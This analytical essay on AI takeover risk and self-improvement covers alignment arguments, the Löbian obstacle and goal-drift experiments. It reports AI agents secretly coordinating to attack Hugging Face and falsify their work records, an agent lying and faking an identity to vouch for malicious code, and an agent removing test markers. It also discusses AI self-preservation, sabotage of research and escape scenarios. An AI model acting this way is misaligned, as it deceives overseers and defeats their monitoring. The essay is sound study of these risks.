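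Both examples are some evidence that a system's aims would not end up random, but weaker evidence that it would keep the right ones. People who use contraception still care about much, but not all, of what evolution favoured. If a system kept most of what its developers taught it but lost its concern for human survival, the result could be as bad as if it had learned nothing.

Another hope is that several superintelligent systems would keep each other in check, so that one with bad aims could not win. Yudkowsky replies that the systems could agree to divide the world among themselves, and if none of them cared about people, none would have a reason to leave people a share. He adds that people could find out whether this safeguard worked only by relying on it, so they would still have only one attempt.

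### How much weak systems can teach

The Mars Observer, an $813 million NASA probe, went silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidizer leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics and chemistry, had experience with earlier probes and could test parts in a vacuum chamber, but no test on Earth fully reproduced eleven months of weightless flight. Steven Adler's *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that Yudkowsky and Soares expect controlling a superintelligence to be harder than even the most difficult space missions, since rocket scientists at least have precise engineering for unfamiliar destinations.

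Testing an AI system is also difficult because the system may be able to tell that it is being tested. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether you can trust them with a billion. A thief would return the ten dollars because it isn't worth stealing. A misaligned system that couldn't yet win against humans would likewise have good reason to behave well.

Critics have often taken this to mean that experiments on weak systems teach nothing. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, accused Yudkowsky in 2022 of blurring the two claims. Christiano expected people to learn a lot about alignment by trial and error, according to quotations collected in the discussion of *Irretrievability*. Yudkowsky says he never claimed otherwise, but argues that people will not learn enough.

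Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, concluded in the same discussion that the disagreement is about how much of what people learn from weak systems carries over to strong ones, and that Yudkowsky's essay contains no argument that could settle it. This seems right, because the stories about Mars show that careful people can test thoroughly and still fail, but not how closely next year's AI will resemble this year's.

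The choice of examples also matters. Carlsmith mentions the moon landing, which worked because engineers had practised in safer but similar enough conditions. Barak, a computer scientist, complains that Yudkowsky and Soares describe accidents in reactors and spacecraft but never reactors that worked or spacecraft that returned safely. Barak also objects to their book's analogy of people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings greater rewards, but the top one explodes and kills everyone, and nobody can see where it is. Barak says experience with AI so far does not suggest that the world is like this.

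Yudkowsky's comment about Before and After replied to that objection. If there is an exploding rung, all the rungs below it will be safe, so a safe climb so far is weak evidence against an exploding rung and no evidence for one. Confidence that the rung exists has to come from a theory of how capable systems behave, and nobody has such a theory that predicts even today's systems well. The lack of one should make people less sure both that the climb is safe and that it is fatal.

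Researchers are trying to learn more from weak systems. In "model organisms" research, named after the species, such as fruit flies, that biologists use because they are easy to study, they create misaligned behaviour in a real model in an artificial setting and test remedies on it. Evan Hubinger, who leads such work at Anthropic, values it because it lets researchers make repeated attempts. Greenblatt told Transformer that basic methods for supervising more capable AI had worked better than he expected.

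But these researchers also accept much of Yudkowsky's point. Leike says they are still working "on easy mode", because the models aren't really superhuman yet. Greenblatt expects a lot of what works now to stop working once models are far beyond human ability. Even the people with the most encouraging results don't treat them as proof that the methods will work on a superintelligence. They expect to improve the methods as models become more capable.

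Sam Marks, another safety researcher, offered a model in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay that makes the disagreement more precise. Each level of capability brings some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and work on weaker systems can reduce it substantially. If the chance of catastrophe is *p*₁ for the first generation, *p*₂ for the next, and so on, with each figure assuming that people survived the previous generations, the chance of surviving *n* generations is

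(1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *pₙ*)

Suppose the first generation carries a 5% risk. If the risk stays at 5%, people have about a 60% chance of surviving ten generations. If each generation's lessons halve the risk for the next, the chance is about 90%. But if the risk doubles each time because capability grows faster than understanding, the chance of surviving five generations is about 8%. Marks expects preparation to make a large difference. Yudkowsky expects preparation to fail when the systems become dangerous enough, and would see the whole series as one attempt.

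### A fairly easy problem can still be fatal

The argument would apply even if alignment were only about as hard as inventing the steam engine, which people managed with ordinary tinkering. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and later inventors made the idea practical. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built the first steam-powered vehicle, but gave it no brakes, since no earlier steam engine had needed any. He is said to have crashed it into a wall.

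Brakes are a simple idea, and a builder who survived the crash could add them. But if you had to build the vehicle in 1765, knowing only about pumps, and any serious mistake would kill you, you would need to think of brakes, steering and whatever else a vehicle needs before you had ever driven one.

The same thing could happen with AI. A developer finds the faults in a system that is almost dangerous, fixes them, and builds a much stronger one by the same methods. This time the methods fail in some small way that a few weeks of work would fix. The developer doesn't get those weeks, because the new system is clever enough to pass the tests that revealed its predecessor's faults. Or the developer knows how to fix the problem but doesn't, for fear that a competitor will finish first.

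This version of the argument is harder to dismiss than the one in which alignment is nearly impossible, but its conclusion is weaker. It holds only if the stronger system has a new kind of fault that proves fatal before anyone notices it. A developer who took smaller steps would have a better chance of finding the fault while the system is still too weak for it to be fatal. So if alignment is this easy, the danger depends heavily on how fast developers go, which people can influence.

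### From a real danger to near certainty

Clymer mainly objects to Yudkowsky's confidence. He reads Yudkowsky as putting the chance of a takeover above 98%, but thinks the premises are compatible with anything from 10% to 90%. A system trained to follow instructions might learn to follow them, or might learn to scheme against its developers, and Clymer sees no argument that makes scheming nearly certain.

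One person replied with a puzzle about the last digit of 139!, the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to 139. The answer is certainly 0, because one of the numbers is 10 and any whole number multiplied by 10 ends in 0. Someone who hasn't noticed this might think each digit equally likely. In the same way, a question may seem open only because you haven't yet seen the reason that settles it.

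That is true, but anyone can check the reasoning about 139! in a few seconds. The person who offered the puzzle conceded that the reasoning about AI is less clear and concise. Many people have studied it for years and still disagree. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. These numbers are personal judgements, but it is hard to explain why they differ so much if the premises make disaster almost certain.

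A lower estimate doesn't necessarily justify going ahead. Even Dalrymple's estimate would be a 5% chance of extinction, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, thinks companies would have to make AI millions of times safer to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors. But a lower estimate does change the kind of argument people need. Almost nobody would start at 98%, whatever the benefits, while at 5% people have to weigh what they would lose by waiting against how much safety they would gain, which is the question on the risk-weighing view.

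### The attack on Hugging Face

The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is the closest thing yet to a test of these arguments. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and Greenblatt to OpenAI for a total of six days to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a much larger event than the short news summary suggested.

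OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. Over roughly five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a popular platform for sharing AI models. Many agents had exercises that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked.

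The agents' reasoning shows they expected the scorer to read the records of their work and disqualify cheats, so they also researched ways to falsify those records. About 7% of the records METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check the agents were trying to evade.

For people who expect to learn from failure, this one was useful because it did not end in a catastrophe and investigators could read more than a thousand records of what the agents did and thought. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has called on companies to log such incidents and investigate the underlying causes of the most serious ones. The incident fits well with Marks's 2022 prediction that AI systems might start to deceive people before they were good at it,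 which would give people some chances to improve their methods.

Others see this as a preview of something worse. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026) describes OpenAI as having effectively lost control of its technology. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) recounts Christiano's scenario, in which a stronger group of agents takes control of the company that made it, copies itself outside the company and spreads through the internet's infrastructure. The Hugging Face agents were trying to get a test score, but the ability to organize in secret would be just as useful for seizing power.

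The details of the incident support the pessimists more than its outcome does. Carlsmith proposed preventing a joint takeover by denying AI systems unmonitored ways to communicate, but in this case hundreds of agents found one that their developer hadn't intended. They also tried to corrupt the records that people would need to learn from the failure. It is also unclear whether human oversight ended the attack, because activity fell after many agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, and METR does not know why so many stopped then.

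The incident also counts against some of Garriga-Alonso's earlier optimism. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, he argued that each new release seemed to cheat less, and that models too weak to take over were also too weak to hide their scheming. The second point partly held, since the agents' written reasoning revealed what they were doing, but they did try to hide it and sometimes succeeded. METR was missing data on some of the activity and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. People can learn from a failure like this one, but they already have to rely on records that they can't fully trust or read for themselves.

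### Who wants to wait, and for what

Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is conditional, although their book's title sounds unconditional. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Book Review*, the claim is that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like present conditions, with anything close to current techniques. Mowshowitz agrees, but would add "probably". On this reading, people could one day build it safely with much better techniques.

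The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025 sets a more political condition. The full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported that over 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon among the supporters.

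A group that broad could probably not have agreed on what "solved" means, and they didn't have to, because the statement leaves scientists to decide what counts as safe. A general theory of alignment would presumably satisfy the scientists, but a long record of methods that worked might too. The ban also applies to superintelligence and not to self-improvement itself, so a laboratory could go on automating its research until the work amounted to developing a superintelligence. Nobody knows exactly where that point is, so it is hard to tell when to stop under the ban, as it is under the solve-first view.

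In November 2026, shortly after joining the board of OpenAI's foundation, Christiano gave three lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he opened the first by saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", which he called the lecture's most important sentence. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens, and that a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. His warning is especially significant because he had long been more hopeful than Yudkowsky about learning from experiments.

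*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes one of Christiano's examples, a test by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude published malicious code to complete a task. When a person got in the way, the agent lied and used a second, invented identity to vouch for the code. Supervisors can't rely on other people's apparent approval if an AI system can fake it.

Christiano, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of a takeover within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He also gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Mowshowitz reports a 50% chance of a disastrous end if developers go as fast as they can (2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). Half of one third is about 17%, which roughly fits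 Christiano's remark that the risk over the next year would be significantly above 10% if developers went at full speed.

Christiano wants laboratories to stop improving their algorithms for now: "I think they should stop that right now" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). His reason, which differs from Yudkowsky's, is that laboratories can't yet protect their models and research secrets from theft. If they saw a dangerous system going wrong and stopped, somebody else could steal the work and continue, so they might feel unable to stop. People could then have only one attempt even if they understood the failure in time. Better security could change this, but not the difference between weak and strong systems.

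Better security would not solve alignment, and Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. But he wants a pause until both security and alignment are ready for the next stage, which demands less than a complete theory. This places him between the solve-first and step-by-step views, because he thinks people can learn as they go if they are able to stop.

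Jeff Clune takes the risks of self-improving AI seriously but co-founded Recursive Superintelligence to build it. Clune gives three reasons in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*. First, superintelligence could cure all diseases and end poverty, which Clune thinks would outweigh the dangers. Second, somebody will build self-improving AI in any case, so people who care about safety should be among those who do. Third, the same methods can make AI safer, for example by automatically searching a model for surprising abilities and faults that developers can then fix.

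These reasons mostly depend on weighing risks, but Clune does not say how large the risk is, so his weighing is hard to check. Even if self-improving AI is inevitable, its timing matters, because ten more years of alignment research could make a great difference to how it turns out, and a new company in the field may shorten that time. Clune's point about safety methods is the most direct answer to Yudkowsky, because an automated search may find faults that people would miss. But developers can safely run the search only on systems that cannot yet defeat them, so its value depends on how many of a stronger system's faults are already present in a weaker one.

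## Whether good aims survive self-improvement

Suppose a laboratory has an AI system that reliably tries to do what people intend, and lets it design its successor. The successor may be a different network, trained on different data, and will have whatever aims that training produces. If each generation's aims are slightly worse than those of the one before, the process can eventually produce a system with bad aims.

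### Why an agent would keep its goals

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system has a reason to protect its goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) explains that a system is more likely to achieve a goal if its future versions also pursue it. A program that tries to win at chess would not turn itself into one that doesn't try to win, because it would then win fewer games. If the argument holds, an aligned system would try to keep its later versions aligned without being told to.

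Everitt and colleagues formalized this argument and found that it holds only for agents that evaluate the future in a particular way. In one example, a chess program's utility function, the rule that scores outcomes, rewards winning. A bug lets the program type a command that replaces this function with one that gives every outcome the top score of 1. Whether the program would use the command depends on which utility function it uses to evaluate the future and whether it foresees that the command will change how it plays.

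A made-up example shows the difference. Suppose the program wins 60% of its games, a win is worth 1, and each game counts for 90% as much as the one before. Playing on is then worth 0.6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 6. After the command, the program would have no reason to play well and would win only 10% of its games.

- A "hedonistic" agent judges the future by the utility function it will have then. It expects 1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …), or 10, and types the command.
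- An "ignorant" agent judges the future by its present function but overlooks the change in its own play. It expects 6 either way, so it is indifferent and may alter itself by accident.
- A "realistic" agent uses its present function and foresees the change. It expects 1 instead of 6, and leaves its goal alone.

Everitt and colleagues proved that this pattern is general. A hedonistic agent can always get the maximum value by rewriting its goal. If a realistic agent starts with the best possible policy for its original goal, every policy it later adopts will serve that goal just as well, at least in the situations it reaches.

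This supports Omohundro's argument, but a realistic agent protects its goal whether or not it is the one its designers intended. If they want to correct a mistake in the goal, the agent will resist. If they meant the goal to change as the agent learned what people value, it will have an incentive to stop learning this. The ability to preserve goals therefore makes it more important to get them right early. The proof also does not rule out another kind of cheating, since an agent that would never rewrite its own goal might still tamper with the chess software so that it reports a win.

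Trained networks don't meet the conditions of the proof, which assumes an agent that has an explicit utility function, predicts exactly what each modification would do, and chooses perfectly. A language model contains no line of code that states its aims. Its developers score it by a rule in training, but it may have learned to pursue something else, and whatever it learned is spread across billions of numbers that nobody can yet fully interpret. The model can't copy its aims into a successor as the theoretical agent can, and it may not be able to identify them precisely.

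The proof also starts with an agent that already chooses perfectly, and so has little to gain from becoming more intelligent. In self-improvement, a limited system has to judge a more capable one. Even if it tries to build a successor that shares its aims, it may be unable to tell whether it has succeeded.

### Approving a successor that nobody can predict

The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, couldn't predict its moves. If they could have, they would have been as good at chess as it was. *Vingean reflection* points out that they still had good reason to believe it was trying to win, because they understood how it searched through possible moves. Similarly, an agent that designs a more intelligent successor has to approve the design for general reasons, without knowing what the successor will do.

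Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares studied this kind of reasoning, called Vingean reflection after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, in a paper that MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced. Much of the work they review concerns agents that rely on mathematical proof. Proof might seem the safest possible basis for trust, but Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had found a serious difficulty with it in 2013. They were studying "tiling" agents, which build agents like themselves, which build more agents like themselves, as a floor repeats one tile. The difficulty, known as the Löbian obstacle, arises as follows:

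1. A parent agent acts only when it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action is safe.
2. It considers building a more intelligent child that uses the same axioms and follows the same rule.
3. It can't check the child's actions one by one, because it can't predict them. It has to reason that the child will do only what it has proved safe, that whatever it has proved safe really is safe, and that the child is therefore safe.
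4. To use this reasoning, the parent must prove that its axioms never lead to a false proof of safety. Since parent and child share the same axioms, the parent would be vouching for its own proofs.
5. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a consistent system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements that it can already prove.
6. The parent therefore can't approve the child, even though the child reasons exactly as the parent does.

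Löb's theorem implies that an agent that trusted all its own proofs could prove anything. Take any claim P, such as "flooding the valley is safe", and suppose that the agent trusts its own proofs of P. Logicians can construct a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then P is true". If L were provable, the agent could prove what L states, and it could also prove that L is provable, by checking the proof. Together these would give it a proof of P, and because it trusts such proofs, it would conclude that P is true. The agent has therefore shown that if L is provable, P is true. This is what L states, so the agent has proved L. L is therefore provable, and P follows.

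The parent can avoid the obstacle by using stronger axioms than the child. An agent at level ten can trust one at level nine, which can trust one at level eight. But each child can then prove less than its parent, which is the opposite of self-improvement, and the chain of trust ends after ten generations.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found ways to avoid this decline, though with strange side effects. In one, each agent trusts the next on a condition it can verify in every case but can't prove in general. The first agent in the chain may then wrongly believe that the standard axioms of mathematics contradict each other. *Vingean Reflection*, an overview of open problems, describes another flaw in this kind of solution. The agent trusts its future self to achieve the goal, so it puts off the work, and its future self does the same forever. A different method avoids this delay by guaranteeing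 trust for some unknown number of further steps, but it is unclear what that number would mean to a real agent.

The obstacle matters less if agents don't need certainty. Fallenstein and Soares thought real agents were unlikely to rely entirely on proofs, and used proof because it was the best available model of abstract reasoning about a successor. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong noted that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which agents that maximize expected utility would keep their properties over time. Today's networks are closer to these agents than to theorem provers, though they don't reliably maximize anything.

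Proof may still have a role. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes that self-modifying programs should have to supply a proof with each modification, an idea that progress in verification and language models has made more practical. This could work for properties that people can define exactly. A laboratory might, for example, require proof that a software change leaves monitoring switched on. But nobody has found an exact definition of trying to do what people intend, so a system could satisfy every proof requirement and still pass on the wrong aims.

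### How small errors add up

An agent that accepts a high probability instead of a proof will sometimes be wrong, and the chances of error accumulate over generations, as in Sam Marks's model of catastrophe. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each generation has a 95% chance of passing on its aims intact, regardless of what happened in earlier generations. The chance that twenty generations all do so is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. At 99%, it is about 0.82. The table also includes failure rates that fall over time.

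| Chance of failure in each generation | Aims intact after 5 | Aims intact after 20 | In the very long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5% | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Always 1% | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 5%, then 5%/2, 5%/3, 5%/4 … | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0 |
| 5%, then half as much each time | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Aims have a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the failure rate falls fast enough that all the rates add up to a finite number. The halving rates add up to 10%. The rates in the third row also keep falling, but their sum grows without limit, so the chance of survival approaches zero.

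However, it gets there extremely slowly, and would still be about 0.49 after a million generations. A laboratory will care more about the next twenty generations, over which a constant 1% rate does about as well as one that starts at 5% and falls slowly. The definition of a generation is also somewhat arbitrary. Four large steps at 5% each carry roughly the same total risk as twenty small ones at 1%.

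The calculation assumes that the generations fail independently, which could make it too pessimistic. Suppose every generation uses the same training method, which has a 5% chance of being unsound and otherwise works every time. The chance of keeping good aims is then 95% after one generation and still 95% after twenty.

It could also be too optimistic. A system that has lost some of its good aims may train its successor less well, or deliberately give it the wrong aims, so one failure makes the next more likely. The failure rate may also rise with capability, if methods that worked on weaker systems stop working on stronger ones.

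The calculation also treats aims as either kept or lost, though small changes might cancel out over time or all push in the same direction. It leaves out repair, too. If people catch and fix four out of five failures before the next generation begins, a 5% failure rate becomes 1%, and the chance that good aims survive twenty generations rises from 0.36 to 0.82. This is the best argument for pausing between generations, but it depends on people being able to recognize failures.

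### What small experiments have found

To put real numbers in the table, researchers would have to run a system through many generations and measure its aims in each one. They have not done this with a frontier system, but they have studied parts of the process in several small-scale experiments.

In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tried to detect drift while a model repeatedly improved its own answers. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 63 programming tasks, 63 school mathematics problems and 63 questions designed to catch common misconceptions. Their software scored each answer, then wrote a prompt that listed any broken rules and asked for a better version. This continued for up to twenty cycles.

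They also calculated a "Goal Drift Index" that compared each of the model's answers with its first. Differences in meaning made up 38% of the index, changes in the statistical spread of answers made up 29%, and differences in format and vocabulary made up the rest. If the index passed 0.44, the software stopped the process.

| Type of task | Average quality, first to last | Average drift | Broken rules |
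|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 to 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 to 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 to 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

The model kept every rule about valid code, which software can easily check. It had much more trouble with truthfulness, where 91 of the 170 violations were fabrications and another 48 were overconfident answers. Good aims are more like truthfulness, because a simple automatic test isn't enough to judge them.

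The experiment gives weaker support to the claim that the safeguards kept the model aligned. Sahoo and colleagues did not run the same process without safeguards, so their effect is unknown. The paper is also inconsistent about how many tasks settled on a stable answer, giving 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another. The index measures changes in the model's answers rather than changes in its aims. Correcting a wrong answer raises the index, and a model that started with bad aims and kept them would score perfectly. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge this last problem and warn that their method may fail with systems capable of deception.

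The cycles in this experiment seem to have changed only the prompt. Real self-improvement also involves retraining, which can damage good behaviour even when the new material is harmless. In 2025 Zheng-Xin Yong and Stephen Bach found that open models became more willing to help with harmful requests after developers trained them to reason through mathematics or programming problems. In their reasoning, the models often identified a request as harmful, then made up a reason to help anyway. Asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, a model might conclude that the user was probably testing the shop's security, though the user hadn't said so. Yong and Bach called this self-jailbreaking, and found that adding a small amount of safety reasoning to the training prevented it.

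This is a clear case of capability training unintentionally weakening alignment. It also suggests that some failures are easy to fix once noticed. A laboratory that tested only the successor's mathematics would have missed the problem, because its mathematics improved.

Pope offers a reason to expect this in *Research agenda supervising AIs improving AIs*. Developers can improve a model through its training algorithm or its training data. Pope tentatively considers changing the data riskier, because current models get most of their behaviour from it, while most improvements to algorithms so far seem to have had little effect on values. If so, a laboratory should worry more when its system chooses what the successor learns from than when it makes training faster.

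The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and others built in 2025, is closer to the popular idea of self-improvement because it is a programming agent that rewrites its own code. Its developers kept an archive of versions, tested each new one on programming tasks and let promising versions produce more. Over 80 rounds, its score on a standard set of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%. The underlying language model stayed the same, so the agent was improving its tools and methods. The developers wrote the procedure for choosing what each version should try to improve, and it also stayed fixed.

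In a separate trial, the developers asked the agent to correct a fault that made it claim to have used tools when it hadn't. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers they used to detect the fault, although they had told it not to. Selection by test scores favours an agent that disables the test as much as one that solves the problem. The developers noticed because they could read the agent's changes, which would be much harder if it were making thousands a day.

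The machine is also designed on the assumption that an agent better at programming tasks will be better at modifying itself. That is reasonable when modifying itself is a programming task. But an agent that programs better isn't necessarily better at preserving good aims, and the machine's main score doesn't measure whether the agent has kept them.

An agent's behavior can change without any change to its code. In 2025 Shuai Shao and colleagues studied agents that update themselves in several ways, including by storing memories of past work, and found that safety often declined. For instance, a customer service agent with accurate memories of refunds earning it high ratings might wrongly learn to offer refunds to people who hadn't asked for them.

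The risk in a laboratory could be higher or lower than these experiments suggest. The models were much weaker than today's best and had little ability to hide what they were doing. Most of the loops left the network itself unchanged, so they can't show whether aims survive a complete retraining. But laboratories have more safeguards and don't usually rely on a new model to inherit its aims. They train each generation afresh to behave well, following principles that people wrote. As long as they do, an error in one model need not pass to the next, so the calculation's link between generations only partly holds.

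That protection weakens as AI takes over the training. If the old model writes the examples and grades the answers, the written principles reach the new model through the old one's judgement. The experiments show that aims can drift in several ways, often without affecting the scores that developers watch most closely. They don't show how high the failure rate is in frontier models, or whether it is rising or falling.

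### An AI with reason not to build its successor

An AI system that cared about its goals might refuse to build a successor if it could not ensure that the successor would share them. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that this makes runaway self-improvement less likely than most people assume. People fear highly capable AI because it might not share their goals, and Salib argues that an AI has the same reason to fear a more capable successor. Salib is responding to the usual argument that an AI would want to improve itself because a more capable system is better at achieving nearly any goal.

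Salib imagines an AI that people trained to make paper clips. It succeeded in training by bending metal, and came to value bending metal for its own sake. The AI then trains a more capable successor with the same scoring rule. The successor discovers that casting clips is more efficient and comes to value casting. It scores better than the original AI, but to the original it is a disaster, because it will use up the metal without bending any. Using the same scoring rule doesn't prevent this, since neither system values what the rule rewards.

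Real systems make this kind of mistake. In an experiment Salib describes, an AI in a simple game got a reward for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce during training, so the AI learned to collect them all. When researchers later put it in a game with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

On this account, whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognizing the risk, improving itself and aligning a successor. If it can improve itself before it recognizes the risk, it will start and then stop once it does. If it can align a successor by the time it can improve itself, it has nothing to fear from starting. Salib thinks the most likely order is recognizing the risk, then self-improvement, then alignment, because most people can understand the danger, a few can improve on the best AI, and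 nobody has solved alignment. Salib therefore predicted that progress would level off when AI reached roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". People would then have time to solve alignment themselves.

Salib wrote the first version of the paper in May 2023, and progress has not levelled off since. AI systems now do a large share of the leading laboratories' research, and there is no sign that they generally refuse to. This suggests that an AI's interest in its own survival will not determine how fast AI improves. It doesn't refute Salib's argument, because the systems may not yet have the kind of stable goals the argument requires.

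Developers can also order an AI to do the work. In the interview *Peter Salib on AI Self-Improvement* (Rozenshtein, Salib and Patja, 2024), Salib said that leading laboratories were deliberately building systems to help with AI research. An AI that refuses can expect its developer to retrain it or use another one, so a successor will probably arrive anyway. The AI may then have to choose between influencing that successor and having no say in it, which would give an AI that cares about its goals good reason to take part.

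If such an AI were misaligned, it might try to give the successor its own aims instead of its developers'. Salib also suggests that AI systems might resist by corrupting researchers' data, adding bugs to their code or producing false results, and that this could save people from building something worse. But a system willing to do that would already be out of its developers' control, and it would be sabotaging the research they need to align its successor.

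Another objection is that a system can become more capable without becoming a different system, for example by running faster, using better chips or copying itself. None of these obviously changes its goals. Salib replies that copies can become rivals. If an AI's goal is to maximize the metal that *it* bends, each copy will try to keep the metal for itself. Salib accepts that faster hardware is less risky for the AI, but thinks a mind running at enormous speed might develop new priorities, and that people would probably notice it building a chip factory.

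The reply about copies works only for goals that refer to the AI itself, and an AI could limit the danger by deleting its copies after each task. It also does not need to build a factory, because laboratories are already buying as many chips as they can. Pope's view that most improvements in training algorithms do not change values also supports the objection. When Claude sped up a small model's training code in Anthropic's test, the gain did not depend on giving the model new aims. A cautious AI could make a lot of progress with improvements like these. The alignment problem returns when somebody uses the faster code to train a larger model.

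Even if Salib is right about the incentive, it restrains only an AI that has lasting goals, foresees that a successor might not share them, and cares enough to hold back. An AI like the ignorant agent, which doesn't consider how a modification will change its behaviour, would go ahead. So would one whose goals were simple enough to copy reliably. Human intentions are complicated and hard to specify, so an AI faithfully trying to serve them might be among the most hesitant to build a successor.

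## How the value of capability depends on alignment

Nobody can guarantee that good aims will survive self-improvement, so people who build a more capable system risk building a misaligned one. The probability of alignment needed to justify building it depends on how much they would gain from an aligned system and lose from a misaligned one.

### The break-even chance

Suppose that a system has a probability *p* of being aligned. An aligned system brings a benefit *B*, and a misaligned one brings a loss *L*. On average, building it is worth

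*pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *L*/(*B* + *L*). If the benefit and the loss are equally large, people need better than even odds. If the loss is three times the benefit, they need a chance of alignment above 75%.

More capability usually raises both the benefit from an aligned system and the loss from a misaligned one, since a system that can design better medicines can also design better poisons. If the benefit is 100, the loss is 300 and the chance of alignment is 80%, the system's expected value is 80 − 60 = 20. Doubling its capability might double both the benefit and the loss, which would raise the expected value to 40. But if the more capable system is also harder to align, so that the chance falls to 72%, its expected value is 144 − 168 = −24, and people would be better off without it.

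For small changes, extra capability adds

*p*Δ*B* − (1 − *p*)Δ*L* + (*B* + *L*)Δ*p*

where Δ means "the change in". If stronger systems are harder to align, the last term is negative, and it grows with everything that is at stake. Extra capability is harmful on balance when this term and the growing loss together outweigh the growing benefit.

The same calculation gives the value of alignment research. Raising the chance of alignment by one percentage point is worth (*B* + *L*)/100, or 4 for the weaker system and 8 for the stronger one. The more capable people expect AI to become, the more they should be willing to spend on alignment research.

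As capability grows, the potential loss may stop growing before the potential benefit does. If a system can already kill everyone, making it ten times as capable can't add to the death toll. But it might still add to the benefits, which would lower the chance of alignment needed to break even. A very dangerous technology could then, in principle, be worth building even with a low chance of alignment.

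### Risky surgery

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die without a great advance in medicine. The paper uses a "person-affecting" standard, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An "impersonal" standard would also count everyone who might live later.

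Bostrom gives the average person 40 more years, because global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He assumes that an aligned superintelligence would cure ageing, so that everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the only alternative is never to build it, launching now raises life expectancy, adjusted for quality of life, as long as the risk *x* that it kills everyone satisfies

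*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀)

Here *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ the quality of life, before and after a successful launch. If quality of life stays the same, the limit is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. This follows from the same break-even rule, since people who stand to gain 1,360 years and lose 40 need only about a 3% chance of success.

The tolerable risk is so high because the potential benefit is so large. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the tolerable risk would be one-third, or two-thirds if life also became twice as good.

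In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic described a deal that would kill 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would be the same as in Bostrom's gamble, where everyone faces a 97% risk of death, but most people would find the deal monstrous. The critic added that the deal is better than the gamble in one way, because the survivors could have descendants.

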